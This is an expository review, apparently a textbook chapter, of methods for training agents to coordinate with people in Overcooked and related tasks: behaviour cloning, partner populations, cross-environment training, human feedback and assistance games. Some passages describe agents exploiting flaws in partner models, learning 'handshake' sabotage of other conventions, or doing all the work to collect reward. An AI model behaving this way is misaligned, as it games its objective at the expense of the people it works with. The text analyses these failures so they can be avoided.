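Carroll and colleagues recruited pairs of players through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. They discarded unfinished games and games that scored below roughly what one person could manage alone. That left 12 to 17 recordings of about 1,200 steps for each of the five standard layouts. As a result, the models were not trained on games from the pairs who struggled most.

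For each layout, the researchers split the recordings into two groups and cloned a model from each. The agent practiced with the training model, and the test model stood in for a new person. Because there was so little data, the researchers gave the models 64 hand-picked features of the kitchen, such as the direction and distance to the nearest onion. The models still sometimes got stuck, for instance by repeatedly walking into each other, so the researchers made them take a random action after three steps in the same position. A model paired with itself usually scored about as well as an average person on three layouts, but did clearly worse in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit.

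On most layouts, an agent that trained with a competent human model from the start never learned to cook properly, because it could collect reward while the model did the work. The researchers therefore began training with self-play and gradually introduced the human model, except in Forced Coordination, where neither player can score alone.

| Agent | Practice partner | Result with the test model | Result with people |
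|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | A copy of itself | Far below its score with itself | Below the best response overall (p = .01) |
| Population training | Three agents that trained together | Also far below its score with itself | Below the best response overall (p < .01) |
| Imitator | None, since it is the training model itself | Usually between self-play and the best response | Not tested |
| Best response | The training model | Better than the self-play and population agents | Best in three layouts, about level with the best rival in two |
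| Ceiling | The test model itself | The benchmark for the other agents | Not tested |

In the test with people, 60 participants each played all five layouts with one type of agent. In some layouts, people scored significantly more with the best-response agent than pairs of people had scored together.

The advantage was smaller with people than with the test model, and it depended partly on which games were counted. The researchers discarded 41 games, some because they were broken and others because the participant mostly watched the agent or got in its way. When the uncooperative games were included, the best-response agent still beat the population agent, but its lead over self-play just missed statistical significance (p = .06). The uncooperative participants knew they were playing with an AI and may have been testing its limits. Some people would do the same with a new robot at work, and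 recordings of two people cooking together contain little of that behaviour.

Carroll and colleagues suspect that the gap narrowed mainly because people adapt. Participants learned which route a self-play agent kept taking and stayed out of its way, which the test model could not do. The human models were also poor in the two layouts where the best-response agent did not clearly do better.

The agent may also have benefited simply because the cloned partner played erratically, regardless of whether it played like a human. Carroll and colleagues think this unlikely, since population training also exposes an agent to several partners and didn't help. But their population had only three members, too few for a strong test. Later researchers have trained agents with much more varied simulated partners and no human recordings, as in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026), which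 tested its agents with 40 people.

People's departures from good play have a pattern that an agent can learn from data. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) used the 2019 recordings to test whether a builder could skip such data and assume that people play well apart from random slips. In the three layouts tested, a self-play agent and a "Boltzmann-rational" model, which chooses better actions more often, both predicted people's actions no better than chance. A model that allowed for consistent personal habits did better than the Boltzmann-rational one.

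### Fewer recordings, more styles

A cloned model normally starts from random weights, so it has to learn both the basics of the task, such as what a pot is for, and how people behave from the same few recordings. Yang and colleagues propose starting from an agent that already plays well. They first train a self-play agent on kitchens drawn at random from about 10¹³ layouts, then copy its weights into the human model and continue with behaviour cloning. They call this starting point an *optimal behaviour prior* because they assume that human play is usually closer to optimal than to random.

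The data came from a simulated person, a program with some settings fitted to real play and others chosen by hand. It played one game with itself in each of 40 layouts, and half of the data was used for training. In five test kitchens, a plain clone that received the full game state delivered no soup. With the prior, the model completed deliveries and scored much closer to the simulated person. Agents trained with the improved models also scored highest with the simulated person in almost every kitchen, though sometimes only narrowly. No real people took part, so the benefit to human partners is untested.

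An agent trained with the plain clone did worse than one trained only with itself, so using a bad enough human model can be worse than using none.

The useless clone and the improved models had nearly the same cross-entropy, so comparing their losses would not have revealed this problem. People choose "wait" on about 55% of steps in this fast game, so a model can predict well by giving "wait" a high probability. If people acted in exactly these proportions, a model that ignored the kitchen and always gave "wait" 55% and the other five actions 9% each would have a loss of 1.41, against 1.79 for a model that gave all six actions equal chances. A builder therefore has to watch the model play as well as measure its predictions. Yang and colleagues add that a realistic score isn't proof either, since a model could get one by memorising its training games.

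A single clone also blends different people. If half the recorded players go clockwise round a ring-shaped kitchen and half go the other way, a clone given only the current position may change direction repeatedly, which few people do. *Generative partner models* keep these styles separate. During training, an encoder compresses each recording into a short list of numbers, z, and a decoder learns to reproduce the player's actions from the state and z. Training also pushes the values of z towards a standard bell curve, so new values drawn from the curve yield new but plausible partners.

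GAMMA, a method of this kind, fits such a model, freezes it and trains the agent with a stream of sampled partners. The agent's objective becomes

max over π of E_z [ J(π, π̂_z) ],

where π̂_z is the partner produced by z and E_z is the average over sampled values. The recordings may come from people or from simulated agents. A builder who has many simulated recordings and few human ones can fit the model to the former and use the latter to find which values of z resemble people. This makes a small human dataset go further, but it can't recover a style that neither source contains, and a value of z halfway between two real styles may produce a partner unlike anybody.

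### Ratings, preferences and corrections

Recordings of teamwork show what people do, but not necessarily how they want a robot to behave. A worker may step aside for a robot that comes too close, and a model trained to imitate that worker will do the same. The builder can ask people for feedback and use it to change the robot's reward instead of its model of the partner.

*A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues, 2026) reviews 20 studies of robots that learn this way, selected from 199 records. All of them had real participants and measured effects on both the person and the robot. Seven used preferences between alternatives and seven used ratings; two of these used both. Four used corrections, one compared the robot's motion with a demonstration, and three combined formats.

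A rating, such as a thumbs up, can serve directly as a reward. A correction marks a specific action as wrong and may also indicate how wrong it was. For preferences, the person watches two robot movements, A and B, and picks one. The builder then needs a reward function r that explains these choices, commonly through the rule

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

If the two options have equal rewards, the model predicts that the person will pick A half the time. If A's reward is higher by 1, it predicts A about 73% of the time. Training adjusts r until these probabilities fit the person's answers, and the robot then learns to maximise r. People can compare options without putting a number on comfort, but the result depends heavily on which pairs the builder shows them.

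Human feedback is too scarce to teach a robot a whole task, so researchers usually train the robot in simulation first, sometimes with synthetic feedback, and then use human feedback to refine what it learned. Half of the 20 studies had fewer than 25 participants. The larger studies did not recruit people representative of the intended users. Only one study measured trust, and only one measured perceived safety.

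Coroiu and colleagues then ran an experiment on when to ask people for feedback. In virtual reality, 44 participants sorted objects from crates while a humanoid robot brought and removed the crates. They could rate whether the robot had kept enough distance from others with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Twenty-three participants opened this question whenever they liked, while the other 21 saw it after every third crate that the robot took to the conveyor belt.

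The prompted group gave more ratings (9.2 per person, compared with 5.2), with no clear difference in mental workload. But 93% of their ratings were positive, and the ratings were almost unrelated to how safe people later said they had felt. Among people who chose when to rate, 78% of ratings were positive, and a one-unit rise in the normalised safety score multiplied the odds of a thumbs up by about 2.9. The size of this difference is uncertain, because the estimate is 1.0 on a logarithmic scale with a 95% interval from 0.13 to 1.9.

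In the prompted group, a thumbs up became slightly less likely as the robot came closer to colliding with the person. There was almost no such trend in the group that volunteered ratings. These estimates don't support Coroiu and colleagues' suggestion that volunteered ratings were more sensitive to physical danger, though the difference between the groups may be due to chance.

The prompts appeared just as the robot finished a job, which may have encouraged praise. The robots always stopped a metre short of anyone, and the participants worked at the researchers' own institute. Another four people gave no feedback and were left out of the analysis, but a robot that waits for comments would learn nothing from people like them. The experiment provides evidence about the quality of the feedback, but nobody trained a robot on these ratings, so it doesn't show whether doing so would improve the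 robot's behaviour.

### How the model goes wrong

A small dataset can miss some of the ways people play. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) still uses the 2019 recordings, with 9 to 14 per layout for training and 3 to 5 for testing. Nine recordings contain at most 18 players. If one person in 20 has a certain habit, the chance that none of those 18 has it is 0.95¹⁸, or about 40%. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) compared cloned models with the original human games in three layouts and found that the clones did not cover the full range of human play.

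More data helps a model copy a player, but it helps less with rare behavior. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI Agents* (2026) cloned players of the card game Hanabi. When the original player was an AI, the correlation between its conventions and the clone's rose from 0.84 with 1,858 games to 0.97 with 20,000. Clones of people matched them well in common situations but failed to reproduce their rarer habits. For example, the clones sometimes played a card without having received a hint about it, as people do, but in different situations.

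Small errors also build up over a game. Suppose a model errs independently on 1% of steps. Over 400 steps, it makes four errors on average and has about a 1.8% chance of making none (0.99⁴⁰⁰). Most of these errors may be harmless, such as a cook taking a wrong step and turning back. But if one error in ten leads to a position the model can't get out of, it gets stuck in about 33% of games (1 − 0.999⁴⁰⁰). Real errors are often not independent, because one mistake can take the model into a situation missing from the recorded data, where another mistake is more likely. *Mastering Zero-Shot Interactions in Cooperative and Competitive Simultaneous Games* (2024) describes cloned Overcooked players that stayed in one spot most of the time.

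Physical robots can fail in the same way. *HABIT* (2026) trained a robot to put food away, using recordings in which a person pointed to show what to do. When tested with no person there and given the instruction in words, the robot waited for a gesture. Adding recordings of the robot working alone fixed this. Training on both sets also made the robot do better with a person present than training on either set by itself.

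Training a best response makes these gaps more dangerous, because reinforcement learning rewards any behavior that scores well with the model, including behavior that exploits its flaws. Suppose the model's training data contains few blocked passages, and the model happens to put down its onion whenever its way is blocked. The agent could learn to block the passage to collect onions, but with a real person it would just be in the way. Yang and colleagues warn that, to exploit such flaws, the agent has an incentive to explore a different mix of situations than two people playing together would encounter.

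An agent can also fail when its model of the partner is only slightly wrong. Carroll and colleagues built a planner that computed near-optimal moves for a known partner. They tested it with two models of human play, a training model and a test model, both learned from the same pool of players. The planner did well when it had the exact model of the partner it would meet. When it planned for the training model but played with the test model, the pair often got stuck in a loop for the rest of the game and scored little or nothing. The planning experiments removed all randomness from the models, which made loops more likely.

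Finally, people behave differently with different partners. A model cloned from two people cooking together isn't trained on how either would treat a robot, and it doesn't adapt during a game. Carroll and colleagues suggest recording people with the current agent, refitting the model to those games, retraining the agent and repeating the cycle. Each round takes more participant time and captures only reactions to the latest agent, so a deployed agent may still have to infer its partner's strategy as they work.

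### When human data is worth its cost

Human recordings are most valuable when a task can be done in several ways and people strongly favour one, as in the two-option game. Learning which option they favour takes little data. If 80% of people always choose A and the rest always choose B, the chance that most of a random sample choose B is about 6% with five people and 0.4% with 15. Learning rare habits requires recordings of far more people. A developer who only needs an agent to handle unusual partners may find it easier to use simulation.

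The effort required also depends on how often the task changes. Carroll and colleagues fitted separate models for each kitchen, which is practical for five fixed layouts. A warehouse that rearranges its shelves every month would need a model that carries over to new floor plans. The evidence that an optimal behaviour prior provides such a model comes entirely from simulated people.

With a fixed budget, recording more people is usually better than recording more games from the same few, since extra games can't reveal a habit that none of the players has. Some recordings have to be kept out of training and saved for the test model, although an agent that scores well with that model may still score poorly with people. For the hospital supply cart, videos of nurses fetching supplies would show which items they need and how quickly, but not whether a nurse waits for a late cart, pushes it aside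 or stops using it. To find that out, the builder would have to record staff with a prototype, starting with staged exercises where a late delivery can't harm a patient.

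## Training with simulated partners

An agent can also learn to work with people without recordings of them. The builder trains a *partner population*, a set of simulated players with different habits and levels of skill, and then trains the agent to do well with all of them. No single simulated player has to resemble a person closely. The builder hopes that an agent that can cope with many different partners will also cope with an unfamiliar person.

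### The two-stage recipe

Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, introduced a simple version called fictitious co-play:

1. Train 32 agents separately by self-play, changing only the random seed.
2. Keep three copies, or checkpoints, of each: an untrained one that acts at random, one from the point where it earned half its final score, and the finished one. This gives 96 partners.
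3. Freeze them all, so that they stop learning.
4. Train a new agent, drawing its partner at random from the pool for every game.

The different seeds supply different conventions, such as travelling clockwise or anticlockwise round a ring-shaped kitchen. The checkpoints supply different levels of skill, and they cost no extra training because the agents pass through those stages anyway. With M frozen partners π₁, …, π_M, the new agent's objective is

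max over π of (1/M) Σ J(π, πᵢ), summed over i = 1, …, M.

Freezing the partners forces the agent to adjust to them. When the members of a population learn together, they tend to end up playing the same way.

Suppose the two-option game lasts ten rounds and the agent trains with a mixed pool, in which half the partners always choose A and half always choose B. An agent that always chooses A averages 5 points. An agent that guesses in the first round and then copies its partner's last choice averages 9.5. Training therefore favours watching the partner, as long as the agent has a memory. If every partner always chose A, the agent would have no reason to learn this, because watching would not raise its score.

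Strouse and colleagues tested which kinds of variety mattered by changing the pool. Besides removing the two early checkpoints, they tried varying the partners' neural networks, giving some a memory and others none, and making some much narrower than others. The scores are average deliveries in a 540-step game:

| Pool used in training | With a human proxy | With varied self-play agents | With untrained agents |
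|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds and checkpoints | 10.6 | 11.2 | 8.6 |
| Seeds only | 4.7 | 6.9 | 1.0 |
| Seeds and varied networks | 7.0 | 8.6 | 3.2 |
| Seeds, checkpoints and varied networks | 9.9 | 11.1 | 8.4 |

Training with early checkpoints as partners more than doubled the score with the human proxy. Partners with smaller networks or no memory helped only when the early checkpoints were left out. This comparison is a crude test of cognitively constrained partners, meaning simulated people with limited memory, attention or planning. A network without memory is a poor model of a distracted nurse, who remembers most things and forgets one, so partners built to make human mistakes might still be useful.

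The researchers then recruited 114 people online. Each played 20 one-minute games across five kitchens, with partners trained in different ways, and earned ten US cents per dish served. People served more dishes with the fictitious co-play agent than with a self-play agent, an agent from a population that had learned together, or an agent trained with a model that imitated human play (p < .001 in each case). Removing the early checkpoints lowered the score with human partners too. Participants also preferred the fictitious co-play agent to the others, though the preference over the agent trained with the human model was only narrowly significant (p = .047).

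In kitchens with two pots, the fictitious co-play agent used both about equally, as people did. The other agents strongly favoured one pot, as Carroll and colleagues' self-play agents had.

### Making the partners differ in ways that matter

Different random seeds don't guarantee different behaviour. If one way of playing is much easier to learn than the others, all 32 runs may learn it, so later methods train the partners to behave differently from one another.

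Maximum entropy population-based training (MEP) adds a bonus for variety to the partners' reward. Entropy measures how evenly probability is spread over the possible actions:

H(p) = −Σ p(a) log p(a), summed over actions a.

MEP applies an entropy bonus to the population's average behaviour. If one of two partners always turns left at a junction and the other always turns right, the average is half left and half right, and its entropy is 0.69. If both always turn left, the entropy is 0. But two partners who each toss a coin to decide also reach 0.69, although they behave identically, so the bonus can produce random behaviour as well as distinct habits.

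Published results conflict on whether MEP improves on fictitious co-play. In Counter Circuit, *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* reports about 110 points for MEP and 94 for fictitious co-play with a human proxy. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* reports the opposite order in cross-play, with 83 for MEP and 107 for fictitious co-play. The test partners were different, and these results don't support a general ranking of the two methods.

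Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh (2023), in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, object to measuring variety by actions at all. Two cooks may take different routes to the same pot and still fit perfectly well with each other's partners. An action-based measure counts them as different, but an agent gains little from practising with both. Their method, CoMeDi, looks for conventions that are *incompatible*, meaning that they score badly when paired. It adds conventions one at a time, training the nth to minimise

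L(πₙ) = −J(πₙ, πₙ) + α J(πₙ, π*) − β J_M(πₙ, π*).

Here π* is the earlier convention that works best with the new one. J(πₙ, πₙ) is the new convention's self-play score, which should be high, and J(πₙ, π*) is its cross-play score, which should be low. The builder chooses the weights α and β. In the two-option game with α = 1 and β = 0, if π* always chooses A, a second A player has a loss of −1 + 1 = 0 and a B player has a loss of −1 + 0 = −1, so training produces a B player.

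Penalizing good cross-play can also teach agents to sabotage games with partners that use other conventions. A simulated cook might begin every game by putting a plate in an odd place. A copy of that cook picks the plate up and the two play well, but a partner with another convention leaves it there, so the first cook stops working. The cross-play score is very low, even though the two conventions may be nearly the same apart from this signal, which Sarkar and colleagues call a handshake.

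Their remedy, the term J_M, uses *mixed-play*, in which a game begins with a random mixture of self-play and cross-play moves, then switches without notice to self-play. Only the score after the switch counts. A cook who sees an untouched plate may still be about to play with its own copy, so it risks a lower score if it stops working. In a small game where two players try to land on the same spot of a beam, agents trained without mixed-play stepped off the beam in 16% of cross-play games, while agents trained with a mixed-play weight of β = 0.5 never did. At β = 1, the supposedly new convention copied the old one exactly in 24% of games, so too much weight on mixed-play reduces variety.

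Sarkar and colleagues tested the agent with 25 people. In the ring-shaped kitchen it averaged 3.68, compared with 2.48 for a version without mixed-play and 2.08 for self-play. An expert human partner averaged 3.25. The study did not include fictitious co-play or MEP. The researchers also checked which of the pool's eight conventions matched the play the agent encountered with people. Of the moments that clearly matched one convention, half matched the first, which was ordinary self-play, and almost none matched three of the others. Much of the pool's variety apparently covered habits that these 25 people didn't have.

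### Partners who want something else

In all these populations, the partners are trained to earn the game's reward, but people may care about other things. One kitchen in *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* allows onion soup or tomato soup, but the tomatoes are far away. Every partner in a fictitious co-play pool learned to cook onions. When a partner started a tomato soup, the agent trained with that pool dropped onions into it and made the soup worthless.

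The paper's method, hidden-utility self-play (HSP), gives each simulated partner a private reward:

R_w(s, a₁, a₂) = Σ wₖ φₖ(s, a₁, a₂), summed over events k.

φₖ records whether event k happened at that step, such as picking up a tomato or delivering a soup. The weight wₖ is how much the partner likes or dislikes that event, and the method draws it at random. The biased partner learns to maximise R_w while a companion learns to maximise the ordinary reward. The method keeps the biased partners whose event counts differ most and fills the other half of a 36-member pool with MEP partners. Leaving the near-duplicates in made the final agent worse in two of three kitchens, even though the pool was larger.

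The researchers prove that for any fixed way of playing, some hidden reward would produce it. The proof covers every person who never adapts, but it shows only that such a reward exists, not that random weights on a short list of events will produce the habits that matter. Somebody also has to write that list. For a hospital supply cart, a builder might include "nurse waits at the bay" and "nurse takes an item from the wrong drawer", but would leave out any event they didn't think of.

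HSP scored 278 with a scripted partner that only put tomatoes in the pot, while the other agents scored between 16 and 23. The script was not in the training pool, but it is the kind of partner that HSP was designed for. HSP's lead was smaller with people. Sixty volunteers, divided among five kitchens, first played freely and ranked the agents by helpfulness, then tried to score as high as possible. They preferred HSP in free play. When they played for points, HSP scored about the same as the other agents in two of the simpler kitchens and clearly higher in Counter Circuit. In a kitchen with three pots, it scored 383 against 317 to 324, largely because the other agents neglected the middle pot.

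The free-play stage was a good idea because people told to maximise their score may work around an inflexible agent, and the score then reflects how well the people adapt.

Adversarial training chooses an agent's partners according to its current weaknesses. This is straightforward in a competitive game, but in a cooperative game the most damaging partner is one that refuses to help, and the agent learns very little from practising with it. Designers therefore have to restrict the adversary to partners that are still trying to do the task. In 2025 Paresh Chaudhary and colleagues combined adversarial training with generative partner models, which can restrict the adversary in this way because it then selects among plausible partners.

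State blocking produces awkward partners more cheaply. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* picks a game state s̃ at random and fines the partner for coming near it:

R̃ = R − α Σ 1 / (‖s′ − s̃‖ + ε), summed over the blocked states s̃.

s′ is the state just reached, ‖s′ − s̃‖ is its distance from the blocked one, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. A partner with a blocked passage has to find another way to make soup, so changing s̃ yields partners that are competent but roundabout. Blocking the only onion dispenser would merely produce a useless partner. The method therefore estimates how much each block lowers the score and, as training goes on, chooses the damaging ones less often.

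The blocked partner and the agent learn at the same time. The agent plays half its games with a copy of itself and half with the blocked partner, without being told what is blocked. In Counter Circuit, the agent scored 168 in cross-play, compared with 38 when trained without the blocked partners and 69 when trained without copies of itself. In a test of 60-second games with 40 people, the agent scored highest in all five kitchens, collided with people least often per delivery and got the best ratings for smooth teamwork. The researchers tuned the agent's settings for each environment but ran the rival methods from their published code, which may account for some of the lead.

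### Changing the kitchen instead of the partner

Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, dropped the partner population altogether. Their agent trains only with itself, but in a different kitchen each time. If m is a kitchen drawn from a generator and J_m is the return in that kitchen, the objective is

max over π of E_m [ J_m(π, π) ].

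Jha and colleagues trained an agent by self-play across many generated kitchens, although self-play produces private conventions. The idea is that a habit such as "go to the third tile from the left" is useless once the tiles move, so the agent has to learn something more general, such as keeping out of the other cook's way. The generator can produce about 10¹⁷ solvable kitchens. Training lasted 3 billion steps and excluded the five standard kitchens.

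Eighty people then played with the agents, 40 in Coordination Ring and 40 in Counter Circuit. The cross-environment agent outscored the fictitious co-play agent (p < .001), even though the latter had trained in the test kitchen. It scored lower than E3T, a self-play method that mixes random moves into the partner's behaviour and trains the agent to predict them. People still rated the cross-environment agent higher than E3T, and it bumped into them least. Jha and colleagues suggest that it may give way to people even when doing so lowers the score.

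E3T and fictitious co-play scored zero with unfamiliar partners in 100 new kitchens. This result matters more than the ranking in two fixed kitchens for any use where the layout changes.

The advantage in the standard kitchens is less certain. Jha and colleagues found that their agent outscored fictitious co-play on average in cross-play. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* also compares the two methods, and reports fictitious co-play ahead in three of the four kitchens it covers in detail, by 107 to 52 in Counter Circuit, 140 to 81 in Forced Coordination, and a margin too small to mean much in Cramped Room. Fictitious co-play had trained for only 30 million steps, a hundredth as many as the other method. The two groups got opposite results from the same pair of methods, so implementation must matter a great deal.

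*Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* combines varied kitchens with varied partners using cross-environment co-play (CECP). Jha and colleagues had earlier tried this combination with standard networks, but it did not work well. CECP first trains six partners by self-play across generated kitchens and keeps an early, a middle and a late checkpoint of each, for a pool of 18. It then freezes these checkpoints and trains the final agent in random kitchens with partners drawn at random from the pool. The six partners and the final agent each train for 3 billion steps, or 21 billion in total.

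The agent also has to predict what the kitchen will look like one step later. Its full objective is

max of E over m and i [ J_m(π, πᵢ) ] − λ L_pred,

L_pred = E [ −log p_θ(sₜ₊₁ | zₜ, aₜ) ].

zₜ is a list of numbers in which the network summarises everything it has observed up to time t, aₜ is the agent's own action, and p_θ is the probability it gave to the state that actually followed. λ sets how much prediction counts compared with cooking. The next state depends on what the partner does as well as on the rules of the game, so the agent can't predict it well without learning something about the partner.

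There is some evidence that the agent infers its partner's skill and adapts to it. A simple classifier could tell from zₜ whether the partner was an early, middle or late checkpoint more often than chance, and it did better as the game went on. The agent's behaviour also varied with the partner's skill. In one position in Coordination Ring, the upper pot held two onions and the nearer pot held one. With a skilled partner, the agent usually used the nearer pot, since it could rely on the partner to add another onion. With a weak partner, it tended to walk to the upper pot and finish that soup itself. The agent seems to track general skill, though, and the researchers found no sign that it captures a particular partner's intentions in detail.

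In the test with people, 73 participants each played one 200-step game with each of six kinds of agent, all in the same kitchen, either Coordination Ring or Counter Circuit. CECP scored significantly higher than fictitious co-play, MEP, CoMeDi, the cross-environment agent and PACE, a method that rewards an agent for identifying its partner. Participants also found CECP the most adaptable. The test did not include E3T, which had outperformed the cross-environment agent with people in the earlier study, so CECP has yet to be compared with one of the strongest available methods in games with people.

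### Does variety explain the results?

Most of these papers explain their results by the variety of the training partners. Strouse and colleagues have the best evidence for this, because they removed one kind of variety, kept the rest of the method, and saw the score fall with real people. The CECP paper contains evidence that points the other way. It measures how much the members of a population disagree about what to do in the same state s:

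JSD = average over s of [ H(average policy at s) − average of H(πᵢ at s) ].

Subtracting each partner's own entropy removes the credit for noise. The result is 0.69 − 0 = 0.69 for the two partners who always turn opposite ways, and 0.69 − 0.69 = 0 for the two coin-tossers.

| Kitchen | CECP | Fictitious co-play | MEP | CoMeDi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination Ring | 0.245 | 0.384 | 0.409 | 0.456 |
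| Counter Circuit | 0.334 | 0.377 | 0.366 | 0.493 |
| Average of all five | 0.299 | 0.309 | 0.336 | 0.429 |

CECP did best in the tests with people, although its training partners were the least varied in both kitchens used. CoMeDi, which had the most varied partners, did worse. Varied action choices alone therefore can't explain the result.

This doesn't refute the general idea, because the measure leaves a lot out. It compares eight agents per method and apparently excludes their early checkpoints, which were the most valuable ingredient in fictitious co-play. It counts a different route to the same pot as a difference, which is the problem Sarkar and colleagues raised. It also covers only one kitchen at a time, whereas CECP's agent played with its partners in a vast number of kitchens. CECP also includes a prediction task, and removing it clearly lowered the agent's cross-play score. But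 nobody has tested the version without that task with people, so the separate effects of kitchens, partners and prediction are still unknown.

Gessler and colleagues argued that unfamiliar kitchen arrangements cause self-play agents more trouble than clashes of convention do, which fits most of the findings. A beginner who leaves onions in odd places, a partner who avoids a passage and a randomly generated kitchen all widen the range of arrangements the agent encounters. If this explanation is right, the number of distinct conventions in the pool matters less than how far the partners take the agent from its own habits without making the task impossible. It would also explain why the cross-environment agent could do well without a population of partners. None of the studies was designed to test this explanation, and a direct test would have to hold the partners' conventions fixed while varying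 the arrangements they cause.

### Simulated partners or human data?

Two studies with human participants disagree on whether an agent cooperates better with people after training with a human model or with simulated partners. Carroll and colleagues found the human model better, but their simulated population had only three members, all trained together. Strouse and colleagues found simulated partners better, using 32 partners trained separately, plus their checkpoints. They also tested a population of 32 trained together, and the number of deliveries it made with people did not differ significantly from that of the agent trained with the human model. The result therefore probably depends on how the simulated population is built.

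The amount of human data probably also matters. Strouse and colleagues recorded five games per kitchen and used half of them for the training model. Carroll and colleagues had more than twice as many recordings, though in both studies the cloned players were poor in two of the five kitchens. Strouse and colleagues showed that a large simulated population beats one weak clone. A builder with hundreds of recordings, or with a generative partner model that separates people's styles, can't conclude much from that result.

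The two-option game suggests that human data is most useful when there's no time to watch the partner first, or when the first mistake does the most harm. Suppose again that 80% of people always choose A and the rest always choose B. An agent that has learned from simulated partners to copy its partner's last choice may happen to open with B. Over ten rounds it averages 9.2, against 9.8 for an agent that has seen human data and opens with A. Over a single round the averages are 0.2 and 0.8.

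The rest of the evidence from people compares simulated methods with each other:

| Method under test | People | Kitchens | Main rivals | Score with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious co-play | 114 | 5 | Self-play, joint population, human model | Highest overall |
| CoMeDi | 25 | 2 | Self-play, an action-based variety method | Highest in Coordination Ring |
| HSP | 60 | 5 | Fictitious co-play, MEP | Level in two onion kitchens, ahead in Counter Circuit and the three-pot kitchen |
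| Cross-environment cooperation | 80 | 2 | Fictitious co-play, E3T | Above fictitious co-play, below E3T |
| State blocking | 40 | 5 | Several earlier methods | Highest in all five |
| CECP | 73 | 2 | Fictitious co-play, MEP, CoMeDi, cross-environment cooperation | Highest overall |

In every row, the researchers were testing their own method. They chose which rivals to include and how carefully to set them up, and in five of the six rows their method did best in at least one kitchen. Every row also comes from Overcooked, with games of about a minute where the papers report the length, so the results don't show what happens when people work with an agent for hours, get bored with it or learn to exploit it. The table is decent evidence that varied training beats plain self-play when agents play this game with people, since several groups found that independently, but it is poor evidence for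 any finer ranking of the methods.

### Choosing a method on a budget

For a task with one fixed layout, fictitious co-play is a sensible start because it is simple and an independent group can easily check it. The partner population can be much smaller than the original 32. When paired with a human proxy, Strouse and colleagues' agent made 8.4 deliveries after training with four partners, 10.2 with 16, 10.6 with 32 and 10.8 with 128. Four partners thus gave about 79% of the 32-partner score with an eighth of the partner training. Early checkpoints are worth including because they need no extra training and are the best-supported part of the method.

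State blocking may need even less training. Its agent trained for 30 million steps, while each of Strouse and colleagues' agents trained for a billion. However, its developers gave several rival methods the same short training, and no other group has yet confirmed its advantage. If users are likely to have aims that the reward ignores, the budget is better spent on HSP and on asking those users which events belong in the list.

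If the layout will change, training in varied environments is worthwhile because a fictitious co-play agent would need retraining for every new floor plan. The builder needs a simulator that can generate layouts in which the task is possible. The cross-environment agent needs 3 billion training steps and no population of partners. CECP needs seven times as many steps, but it did better with people in the one study that compared them. Spending the whole budget on training would be wasteful with either method, because a few dozen hours with real users will reveal failures that no simulated partner was built to cause.

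A poor population usually shows itself before any person meets the agent:

- All the partners follow the same plan, as when every one of them cooked onions. Watching a few games from each will reveal this faster than a diversity score.
- Partners from different runs play together as well as they play with their own copies. Extra partners of this kind add training time and little else.
- Partners score almost nothing together and make odd, repeated gestures at the start of a game. They may be using handshakes, and their apparent incompatibility is sabotage.
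- The agent does well with skilled partners and collapses with beginners. Without early checkpoints, Strouse and colleagues' agent fell from 6.9 deliveries with varied self-play agents to 1.0 with untrained ones.
- The agent acts the same way in the same position whoever its partner is. It has then probably found one routine that suits the pool on average, and it won't adjust to a person.
- The agent does all the work itself. A pool with too many useless partners rewards this, and the score alone can hide it.

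## Helping when the person's goal is unknown

Most of the training methods described so far give the agent and its partner a single score fixed in advance, such as 20 points for a soup. In a home or hospital ward, often only the person knows what they want. A robot that sees someone take a mug from a cupboard can't tell whether they are making tea or need water to swallow a pill. If the builder programs in a score anyway, the robot will help efficiently with the goal the builder guessed, which may not be the person's.

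### The assistance game

An *assistance game* keeps the shared reward but hides part of it from the robot. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define it as

⟨S, {A_H, A_R}, T, {Θ, R}, P₀, γ⟩.

In the cooperative Markov game, S, T and γ are the states, transition function and discount factor, and A_H and A_R are the person's and the robot's actions. Θ is the set of possible goals, and P₀ gives the probability of each starting state and goal. The game begins with a random draw of a goal θ, which only the person sees. Both players receive the reward R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), but the robot can't calculate it without knowing θ.

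The robot always aims to increase the person's reward rather than copy their desires. If it learns that someone wants coffee every morning, it should bring them coffee and not want any itself.

This gives the robot a reason to learn the goal and the person a reason to teach it, without a separate reward for either. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example, a person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and then a robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If the person values a paperclip at 0.49 and a staple at 0.51, two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1.00. If the person makes two staples, a robot that assumes the person simply made the most valuable pair infers a strong liking for staples and makes 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. Making one of each therefore loses the person 0.02 on the first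 two items but adds 4.1 to the value of what the robot makes.

What an action reveals about the person's goal therefore depends on what they would have done if they had other goals. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) describes this dependence on the person's whole strategy as a distinctive feature of assistance games.

The robot doesn't have to remember everything it has seen. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that some best pair of strategies needs only the current state and the robot's *belief*, meaning the probability it gives to each goal. After each action, it can update this belief with Bayes' rule:

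P(θ | a_H, s) ∝ P(a_H | s, θ) P(θ).

Suppose a person at first seems equally likely to want tea or medicine. If 90% of people who want tea take a mug, and 60% of people who want medicine do, then once the person takes a mug, the probability that they want tea rises to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.30) = 60%.

### Acting or waiting

The robot could now fetch the tea. Suppose helping with the right goal earns 10 points and helping with the wrong one loses 8. Waiting loses 1 point, but the person's next move, towards the kettle or the pill box, will reveal the goal.

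- Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 8 = 2.8 on average.
- Waiting and then helping is worth 10 − 1 = 9.

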